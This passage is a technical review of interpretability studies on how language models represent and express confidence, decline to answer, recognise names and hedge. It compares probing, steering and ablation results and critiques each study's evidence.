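GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. Adding its Phase 1 confidence to a regression on the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241, and the two had effects of similar size. Leaving out the small effect of difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when

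T ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o declined half the time even when its confidence was well above the threshold set in the prompt. Its decisions depended on both confidence and threshold, but it did not compare them as instructed. Of the four models, DeepSeek came closest to weighting the two equally.

The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. So whether Gemma acts on its confidence at all depends a good deal on how the request is worded.

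Phase 4 is good evidence that an instruction can change how readily a model declines. It is weaker evidence about the effect of confidence, because the researchers manipulated only the threshold. For confidence, it provides a correlation, as Phase 2 did, but a stronger one. Stated confidence also predicted declining beyond what the option probabilities predicted.

The researchers also tested whether the models use information like that read by error probes. They trained a probe on Gemma's Phase 1 activations, just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was only 0.59. After they accounted for the two measures of confidence, what remained of the probe's prediction was no better than chance at predicting whether Gemma would decline (AUROC 0.51). They conclude that Gemma's decision doesn't rely on privileged access to whether its answer is correct.

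The same activations did contain other information related to declining. After the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, a probe trained to predict declining still had an AUROC of 0.77, even though Gemma could not decline when they recorded the activations. The researchers don't know what this information is, and it may matter more to the decision than the confidence they measured.

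### Recognizing a name

Multiple-choice questions can give the model an explicit option to decline. In ordinary conversation, whether the model says "I don't know" may depend partly on whether it recognizes the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated this in Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Tiwari and colleagues used to split activations into features.

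They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they looked for features that were active at the last token of a name in one group but not in the other. A feature's score for detecting unknown names was

s = (share of unknown names for which it is active) − (share of known names for which it is active)

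They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four categories, so a feature that scored well only on basketball players could not come first. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and it could make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. The model declined a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown without steering, but made up an answer when the known-name feature was added. The researchers compared these effects with those of ten random features.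 The results in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

The steering vectors were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so, as with inference-time intervention, the effects may not reflect ordinary runs. An ablation gives better evidence. For a feature with direction *d* (a vector of length one), the researchers changed every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

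W′ = W − W d dᵀ

After this change, no component could write along *d*, and the model declined far fewer questions about unknown names. This suggests that the model used the feature to decline on ordinary runs, though the random features were a control only for the steering, not for the ablation.

The unknown-name feature could trigger a refusal directly, or it could stop the model from recalling anything, leaving it without an answer. Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence for an effect on recall. Adding the feature reduced attention to the name from certain attention heads that normally carry facts about it to the end of the prompt. In either case, recognition affects behavior before the model starts its answer.

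#### A default refusal that fails

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude. A circuit that leads to "I don't know" is active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit, and Claude answers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations occur because these features suppress the circuit when they should not.

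This could happen when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. For example, a model might recognize Yokozuna as a wrestler without having stored his birth year. Recognizing him would then switch off the refusal, and the model would produce a plausible year. The opposite may have happened with the Victoria question, which Mistral declined, since a first name alone doesn't identify a particular person. No one has tested this explanation on those two questions.

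An error of this kind looks sincere because the signal that normally makes the model decline would indicate that the name is familiar, and the confident answer would match that signal. The signal itself would be wrong, as when unit *u* in network B fails to turn on for a hard question. This would also fit the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, in which the model recalls something about the subject and a probe finds few signs of error.

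The error would be sincere only if the rest of the computation behind the answer contained no usable sign of doubt. The model might still give the year a low probability, and other features might indicate a problem. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such features in a chat version of an earlier Gemma model, after removing the questions the model had declined. The best feature, measured just before the answer, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active in sentences about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. A model can therefore recognize a name and answer while its activations contain decodable information about the coming error, whether or not it can use that information when it answers.

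### Unfamiliar names that models still answer

The opposite failure, where the model's activations indicate that a name is unfamiliar but the model answers anyway, is a better candidate for misreporting. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Polish language models on famous athletes and invented ones. Even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, a linear probe distinguished the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99. Yet the models almost always wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. They refused only twice in the whole experiment, and both refusals came from the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

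The prompt did not prevent models from declining. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B refused in all five samples for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 real but obscure ones, compared with 7 of 42 famous ones. The similar rates for invented and obscure athletes suggest that its refusals depend on how familiar the athlete is to the model, not on whether the athlete exists.

The Polish models might resemble network A, in which case their false biographies would not be misreports. Or the signal might be connected to refusal, but too weakly to overcome the tendency to continue a biography. Steering and ablation could help distinguish these cases.

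*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) steers refusals along a familiarity direction, but acknowledges two limits. The direction was derived from the same names used to test it, so the measured effects may be too large. The steering was also applied at every generated token, so it shows that the direction can affect refusals, but not whether it normally does. Spelling also explains part of what the probes detect. A classifier using only short letter sequences from the names reached an AUROC of 0.79, while the probes scored 0.86 to 0.93.

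A post on an online forum reports an informal experiment that found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. About 30% of the 3,369 questions were unanswerable, for example because they asked for predictions or opinions or contained a contradiction. By layer 15, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 97.4%. But Llama declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. Along the direction separating the two groups, the unanswerable questions that Llama answered were slightly further toward the unanswerable end than those it declined.

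The experiment's author concludes that Llama's knowledge of what is answerable is separate from its decision to decline. The reported counts support a separation, since Llama also declined 27% of the answerable questions and declined the unanswerable ones no more often. The counts don't show that Llama was concealing doubt, because someone can discuss a matter of opinion without claiming to know the answer, and an answerable trivia question may concern a fact the model never learned. The probe could also have picked up the typical wording of questions about opinions or the future. The experiment didn't change the activations, so it can't show whether Llama was able to use the information.

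### When reasoning models go back

A model that reasons in writing can act on doubt by checking its work instead of declining to answer. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three such models, each with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers looked at answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. On average, the models proposed an answer about eight times per question. In 84–89% of attempts, every proposal gave the same answer, so most of the backtracking did not change the answer.

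Cheng and colleagues built two directions for each model. For the confidence direction, they stopped the model after a proposal, added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings. The commitment direction was the difference between activations at final proposals, after which the model stopped reasoning, and activations at earlier proposals.

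They added and subtracted each direction and measured the confidence rating and the probability that the next word would signal backtracking, such as "Wait" or "But". The table shows the difference between adding and subtracting, using each model's best version of each direction.

| Model | Direction | Gap in backtracking probability | Gap in confidence rating (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
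| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, although the researchers had not used backtracking to construct the confidence direction. But the commitment direction had little effect on the ratings. The two directions were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers that mattered most.

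One explanation is that the commitment direction acts on the next word rather than on the assessment behind it. Cheng and colleagues found that pushing it toward backtracking promoted words like "But" and "However". In Olmo, pushing it the other way promoted the marker that ends the reasoning. The confidence direction in Olmo was instead associated with words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. A vector that makes a model stop therefore doesn't necessarily make it more confident, and the same concern applies to the vector for declining in Gemma 3.

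Steering with the confidence direction also affected longer stretches of reasoning. When the researchers steered toward confidence from the middle of an attempt onward, the models made about four fewer proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Steering toward doubt added nearly five proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Steering weakly toward confidence from the start shortened the text by 8–20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On a set of competition problems, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, so some of the suppressed doubt had apparently been useful.

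It is less clear whether the models rely on this direction without steering. In Olmo and Qwen, activations further along the confidence direction tended to precede commitment, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the DeepSeek model, the correlation was zero, although steering along the direction worked very well. Its activations did correlate with the probability that the next word would signal backtracking, so the direction may affect the model's immediate tendency to backtrack without determining whether it eventually stops. Cheng and colleagues say that their steering results don't guarantee that models naturally use the direction as strongly as steering applies it.

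Models also sometimes stop without being confident. Cheng and colleagues report attempts that end with a remark to the effect that, after so much time, the model will just go with its current answer. If the final reply then gives that answer without qualification, someone who reads only the reply cannot tell that the model's text expressed doubt just before. Because the doubt is written in that earlier text, the final answer can draw on it, and it can be found without a probe.

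## Experiments on stated confidence

To judge whether a stated confidence is a misreport, we need to know what produced it. The model might work out a rating only when asked, or it might have already evaluated its answer and then report the result on request. In both cases, the rating might depend on something other than how likely the answer is to be right.

### When the model forms its rating

Kumaran and colleagues compared these two possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, mainly using trivia questions. Their prompt contains a question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break and more than a hundred tokens of instructions about the ten confidence classes. It ends with a colon, after which the model writes its rating. The ratings were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12.

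The line break comes before the request for a rating. If Gemma computes its confidence only when asked for a rating, changing the activation at the line break should have little effect on the rating. If it evaluates the answer in advance, the line break is a likely place to find the result.

The researchers first steered Gemma with a vector computed from 25 questions it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". The vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the line break raised the confidence rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or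 at an earlier colon in the instructions.

The pushes were 6% or 15% of the size of the activation. The smaller push stayed within the normal range of variation and still moved the ratings. The larger push went outside that range, although Kumaran and colleagues report that all their interventions stayed within it. Their figures show that, at the line break, the activation after the larger push had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 to the original, while 95% of ordinary pairs of activations had a similarity of at least 0.998.

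The next experiment used patching. Replacing the answer's activations with averages lowered Gemma's high confidence ratings to the bottom class. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token brought back none. Restoring the activation at the final colon in late layers brought back nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the model converts that activation directly into the rating.

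Ablating the activation at the line break in a single layer partly disrupted Gemma's ratings, so Gemma seems to use it on ordinary runs. The same ablation had no effect in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, even though patching at the line break worked there too. Probes could also predict Magistral's rating from its written reasoning, most accurately from the last token. Magistral may have had a second copy of the information there, which would explain why the ablation had no effect.

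#### Swapping confidence between questions

These results could also arise if the line break stored the content of the answer rather than an evaluation of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break activation from one question into a run on another, leaving the second question and its answer in place. This moved the second question's confidence rating toward the first's, lowering high ratings and raising low ones. Copying between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. On multiple-choice questions and in Magistral, copying mostly worked to raise ratings, perhaps because the models gave so few low ones.

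The swaps are good evidence that the activation at the line break carries information related to confidence, and that this information transfers between questions. They don't show whether Gemma has already assessed its confidence by that point or has only stored information it can use to do so later. For example, the activation might encode that the answer is an unfamiliar name, which Gemma turns into a low rating only when asked for one. Copying that activation into another run would lower the rating there too.

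#### Blocking the routes

In the last experiment, the researchers prevented some tokens from attending to others. The table shows how often this changed Gemma's rating with the long prompt. As a control, they stopped the final colon from attending to the token after the line break, which changed about 10% of ratings.

| Attention blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
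| From all later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the line break can still attend to it | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, but the line break can still attend to it | 40% |

Blocking the final colon's attention to the line break had no effect with this prompt, probably because the information could travel through the instructions in between. The researchers then tried a much shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. With that prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings, mostly when applied around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect peaked in layers 22 to 28. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

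Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the final colon doesn't compute confidence from scratch, and the first row of the table supports this. But the last row suggests that the rating doesn't depend on the line break alone. When the line break could attend to the whole answer but no other later token could, 40% of ratings changed. Most of those other tokens belong to the instructions, which come after the request, so Gemma may do some of the evaluation there. The researchers describe early evaluation as the dominant route in their experiments, not the only one.

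It is also unclear whether Gemma evaluates its answers in this way during an ordinary conversation. The prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave before, which may encourage evaluation. Reading an answer in a prompt produces the same activations as writing it, as Kumaran and colleagues argue, but only if all the preceding text is the same. Here the preceding text differed, because the prompt that produced the original answers began with instructions about confidence.

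### An evaluation that comes after the answer

Gemma chooses the answer's first token at the colon just before the answer. Steering, patching and ablation at this colon did not affect the rating. Steering at the first answer token didn't either, but steering at the last answer token did. Linear regression on the line break explained about 75% of the variation in the rating, compared with about 20% for the colon before the answer.

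According to the argument from order, the answer can't misreport an evaluation that forms only at the line break after it, but a later statement such as "I'm certain" could.

Signals from before the answer, like the score for Yokozuna, may share a source with later ratings, such as how well the model recalls the subject, but finding such a signal isn't evidence that the model uses it to produce the rating. Because the answer was already fixed in the prompt, the failed interventions before the answer could show only that Gemma's later rating didn't depend on that position, not that Gemma had no uncertainty there.

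The later evaluation was also no better than token probabilities at detecting errors. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly above the rating's 0.71. But the rating clearly depends on more than token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and adding the line-break activations to the regression explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

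### Ratings that predict commitment

Some of this additional information may concern whether the model will keep its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested this with a two-stage task. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told about the second stage. It then sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know."

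For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

A gap of zero means that the measure predicts the decision and correctness equally well. The test covered four models that didn't reason in writing and two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving eight combinations. The median gap was 0.13 for ratings in words, with a range of 0.05 to 0.26, and 0.02 for answer probability. Answer probability also detected errors better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings.

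Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern on four sets of questions. The gap for their ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Answer probability is harder to interpret in these models because they may resolve much of their uncertainty in the written reasoning, before producing the answer token. Kumaran could compute answer probability for seven combinations, and in four of them it detected errors less well than the rating did.

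#### A gap without any bias

A gap alone doesn't show that a rating is about anything other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model produces 40 answers, ten at each of four confidence levels, and withholds every answer with a confidence below 0.6.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | show |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | show |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | withhold |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | withhold |

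Confidence predicts the decision here with an AUROC of 1.0, because the model decides by confidence alone. Confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, because some confident answers are wrong and some doubtful ones are right. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.24, close to the largest that Kumaran found, even though this model's confidence is an excellent estimate of correctness.

Kumaran tries to solve this problem by subtracting from each rating the part that answer probability predicts. Kumaran argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither the later decision nor correctness. But the remainder predicted the later decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

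The argument is flawed because noise in a rating can also affect a decision. Someone who mistakes a hard question for an easy one will probably rate their answer too highly and also stand by it. Their mistake predicts whether they stand by the answer but not whether it is right. The same would be true of a model that withholds an answer whenever its noisy estimate falls below a threshold, which is how Kumaran describes the alternative to be ruled out. Both explanations therefore predict the main result. Simple noise fits less well with the few combinations where the remainder ranked wrong answers above right ones, with AUROCs as low as 0.40.

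#### Commitment inside Gemma 4

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B, using activations from just after the answer, before any mention of the later decision. A probe for that decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the model's ratings and answer probability combined. A probe for correctness reached 0.66. Probes on activations from the end of the question, before the answer, reached 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness.

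Most of what predicts the decision became readable only after Gemma had answered. The score for correctness at the end of the question was low, while question-only probes did better on trivia and birth years, possibly because choosing correctly among four options also depends on how tempting the wrong options are.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built one vector from high and low ratings and another from high and low answer probabilities. The two partly overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers tested, so Kumaran removed from each the part that lay along the other. Pushing Gemma's activations toward low confidence along what remained of the rating vector made it withhold more answers. Pushing them toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma withheld few answers to begin with. Pushing them along what remained of the answer-probability vector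 also changed whether Gemma answered.

This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between ratings and decisions would be. But Kumaran took the vectors from activations after the answer and added them at the end of the later prompt, where Gemma makes its decision. The experiment therefore shows that a direction associated with ratings can influence the decision at that point, but not that the state after the answer normally influences it.

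#### What a high rating reports

If ratings partly reflect a model's tendency to commit to an answer, confident errors are harder to classify. Suppose Gemma rates a wrong answer at 95% and would also show it to a user if given the choice. The rating may accurately reflect the state that produced it, but it will mislead anyone who reads it as a 95% chance of being right.

A researcher could call this a misreport of Gemma's uncertainty only after showing that something indicating a lower chance of success was available when Gemma wrote the rating. The poor match between ratings and correctness doesn't show this. Answer probability might be such a signal, since it predicts errors better in these models, but the probability that produced an answer may not be available when the model later rates it.

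### The claim that models know but fail to say

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that this information is present and describe poor ratings as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, trivia, exam questions and TruthfulQA.

The researchers asked each model to solve a problem, to estimate its chance of solving the problem without attempting it, or to do both. They trained two linear probes on activations at the end of the prompt, one to predict the share of 50 attempts that would be correct and the other to predict the model's stated confidence. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in Qwen's success rate and up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. Both quantities can therefore be decoded before the model writes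 anything.

The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that Qwen probably represents its likelihood of being right separately from the confidence it states.

#### How much a small cosine shows

A cosine near zero is what unrelated directions would normally have. If two directions in a space of *d* dimensions are chosen at random, their cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of

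1 / √d

Qwen's activations contain 3,584 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Among 28 random pairs, one for each of Qwen's layers, the largest cosine would typically be close to 0.04. The result is therefore evidence against a single shared direction, but it isn't evidence that a special mechanism keeps the two apart. The same is true of the cosine of −0.01 that Kumaran reports between the directions for correctness and commitment in Gemma 4.

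Two probes can also point in different directions while detecting the same thing. Suppose an activation stores a signal *s* twice, as the pair (s, s). One probe could have weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is zero, but they always give the same reading.

Miao and Ungar address this problem by finding ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76° to 80°, depending on the layer, compared with about 79° for random sets. After the ten accuracy directions were removed, the confidence probe still explained 96–99% as much variation as before. After the ten confidence directions were removed, the accuracy probe still explained 72–96% as much. This is much better evidence that the information is mostly separate, although there seems to be some overlap in certain layers.

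Probes for stated confidence and accuracy will also usually rely on different information if the ratings are poor, meaning that the two are only weakly related across questions. The geometry then shows the mismatch inside the model but not its cause. The model may base its rating on something else because it has no estimate of its own accuracy, while the accuracy probe creates an estimate by combining signs of difficulty, as the probe on network A did.

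#### Solving and rating together

The relation between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy changed with the task. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed the directions from differences between average activations instead of probe weights. When Qwen only rated its chances, the cosine between the two directions was up to 0.26. When the prompt asked it to answer and rate its chances, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were partly opposed. A cosine that far from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

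They call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to a conflict between solving a problem and judging one's own ability. But they asked Qwen to give the rating first and the solution second, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before Qwen had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore cannot have changed how Qwen prepared its rating, though the request to solve the problem may have.

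#### A correction that comes from outside

Miao and Ungar then steered the ratings. To build their vector, they asked for ratings under eleven sets of instructions, such as one telling the model to be extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they took the difference between the average activations that led to ratings above 75% and those that led to ratings below 25%. Adding the vector changed Llama's average rating on trivia from 48% to 18% with the strongest downward steering and to 88% with the strongest upward steering.

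The high and low ratings of a question came from different instructions, so the wording of the prompt varied even within the same question, although they say that comparing activations within a question controls for it. The vector may largely represent compliance with a request for higher or lower numbers. The strongest pushes in this test were 75% of the typical size of an activation, compared with 6–15% in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues.

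To correct poor calibration, they use the accuracy probe to predict how likely the model is to solve a problem, convert that prediction into a steering strength with a formula, and apply the vector at that strength to move the rating to the desired value. On mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

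These are large improvements, but they don't show that the models failed to express something they knew. The researchers trained the probe on marked answers and used it to determine what each rating should be. They could have obtained similar calibration by printing the probe's prediction and ignoring the model's rating. A text classifier that predicted accuracy equally well from the words of the problem, without using the model's activations, would also have worked.

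A more direct test would change only the accuracy direction and check whether the model's confidence rating changed accordingly. If erasing the direction had no effect on the rating, but other interventions increased its influence, there would be stronger evidence that the model has information about its accuracy and fails to use it when rating its confidence. So far, the evidence shows that accuracy can be decoded from the activations and that the ratings are easy to change.

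### Training a model to give better ratings

Another way to improve ratings is to train the model itself. Cacioli (2026) did this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, almost 98% of the model's ratings were at or near the maximum, and their AUROC was 0.554, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The model's uncertainty over the first token of its reply had an AUROC of 0.701, and probes reached between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

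Cacioli sampled ten answers to each training question and turned the number of right ones into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right. This left almost no examples with low confidence, and training made the ratings slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.509. After seeing this result, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501.

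The second result was not part of the registered plan, so it needs replication. The trained model used only two ratings, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Still, the result shows that a small model can learn to express much more information about its errors in words.

The targets depend on an answer key because they count right answers, although Cacioli presents them as coming from the model's own consistency and not from an external judge of correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target is 5%. The method is therefore close to the P(IK) training of Kadavath and colleagues, except that the model writes its estimate as text. It shows that training can connect information about errors to a rating, but not that the original model had a usable estimate and left it out.

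### Doubt expressed in ordinary words

People seldom ask a model for a number, and are more likely to notice whether an answer contains a word like "maybe". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied this kind of hedging. They had another language model judge how much doubt each answer expressed, and compared the result with how much the model's sampled answers differed in meaning. For the second measure they used semantic entropy,

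H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of sampled answers with meaning *c*. If every sample names Bournemouth as England's 29th largest city, H is zero. If half the samples name another city, H is 0.69.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on web searches and 0.05 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The PopQA figure overstates the mismatch because Llama declined 43% of those questions. When a model declines every time, it expresses a lot of doubt, but its samples all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is low. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy is misleading in such cases. They also found many wrong answers with varied samples but little hedging, which is a more worrying mismatch.

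They then looked for a direction associated with hedging. They took activations at the end of questions that led to hesitant answers and subtracted activations at the end of questions that led to assertive ones. The resulting directions were similar across all three datasets. Adding such a direction made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

These activations come before the answer, unlike the line-break activations that control Gemma's numerical ratings. A hedge at the start of an answer has to depend on what precedes it, so hedges and numerical ratings may have different origins. But Ji and colleagues steered every token, not just the end of the question, so they didn't show that the activations before the answer are enough to produce a hedge.

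To reduce confident errors, they steered the model toward doubt when semantic entropy was high and its usual answer expressed little doubt. Averaged over the three datasets, Llama's rate of confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. About two thirds of this reduction came from fewer wrong answers, and the rest came from hedging the wrong answers that remained. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

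Random vectors also reduced confident errors, which suggests that some of the benefit came from disturbing answers that were already likely to be wrong. On TriviaQA, the rate fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the hedging direction. The hedging direction had a much clearer advantage on web searches, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the hedging direction.

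As in Miao and Ungar's correction, the researchers decided when the model should express more doubt. They set the steering strength according to the model's uncertainty, which they either measured by sampling several answers or predicted with a probe. A model writing a single answer may have a related signal in its activations, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses such a signal when it chooses between "Bournemouth" and "maybe Bournemouth".
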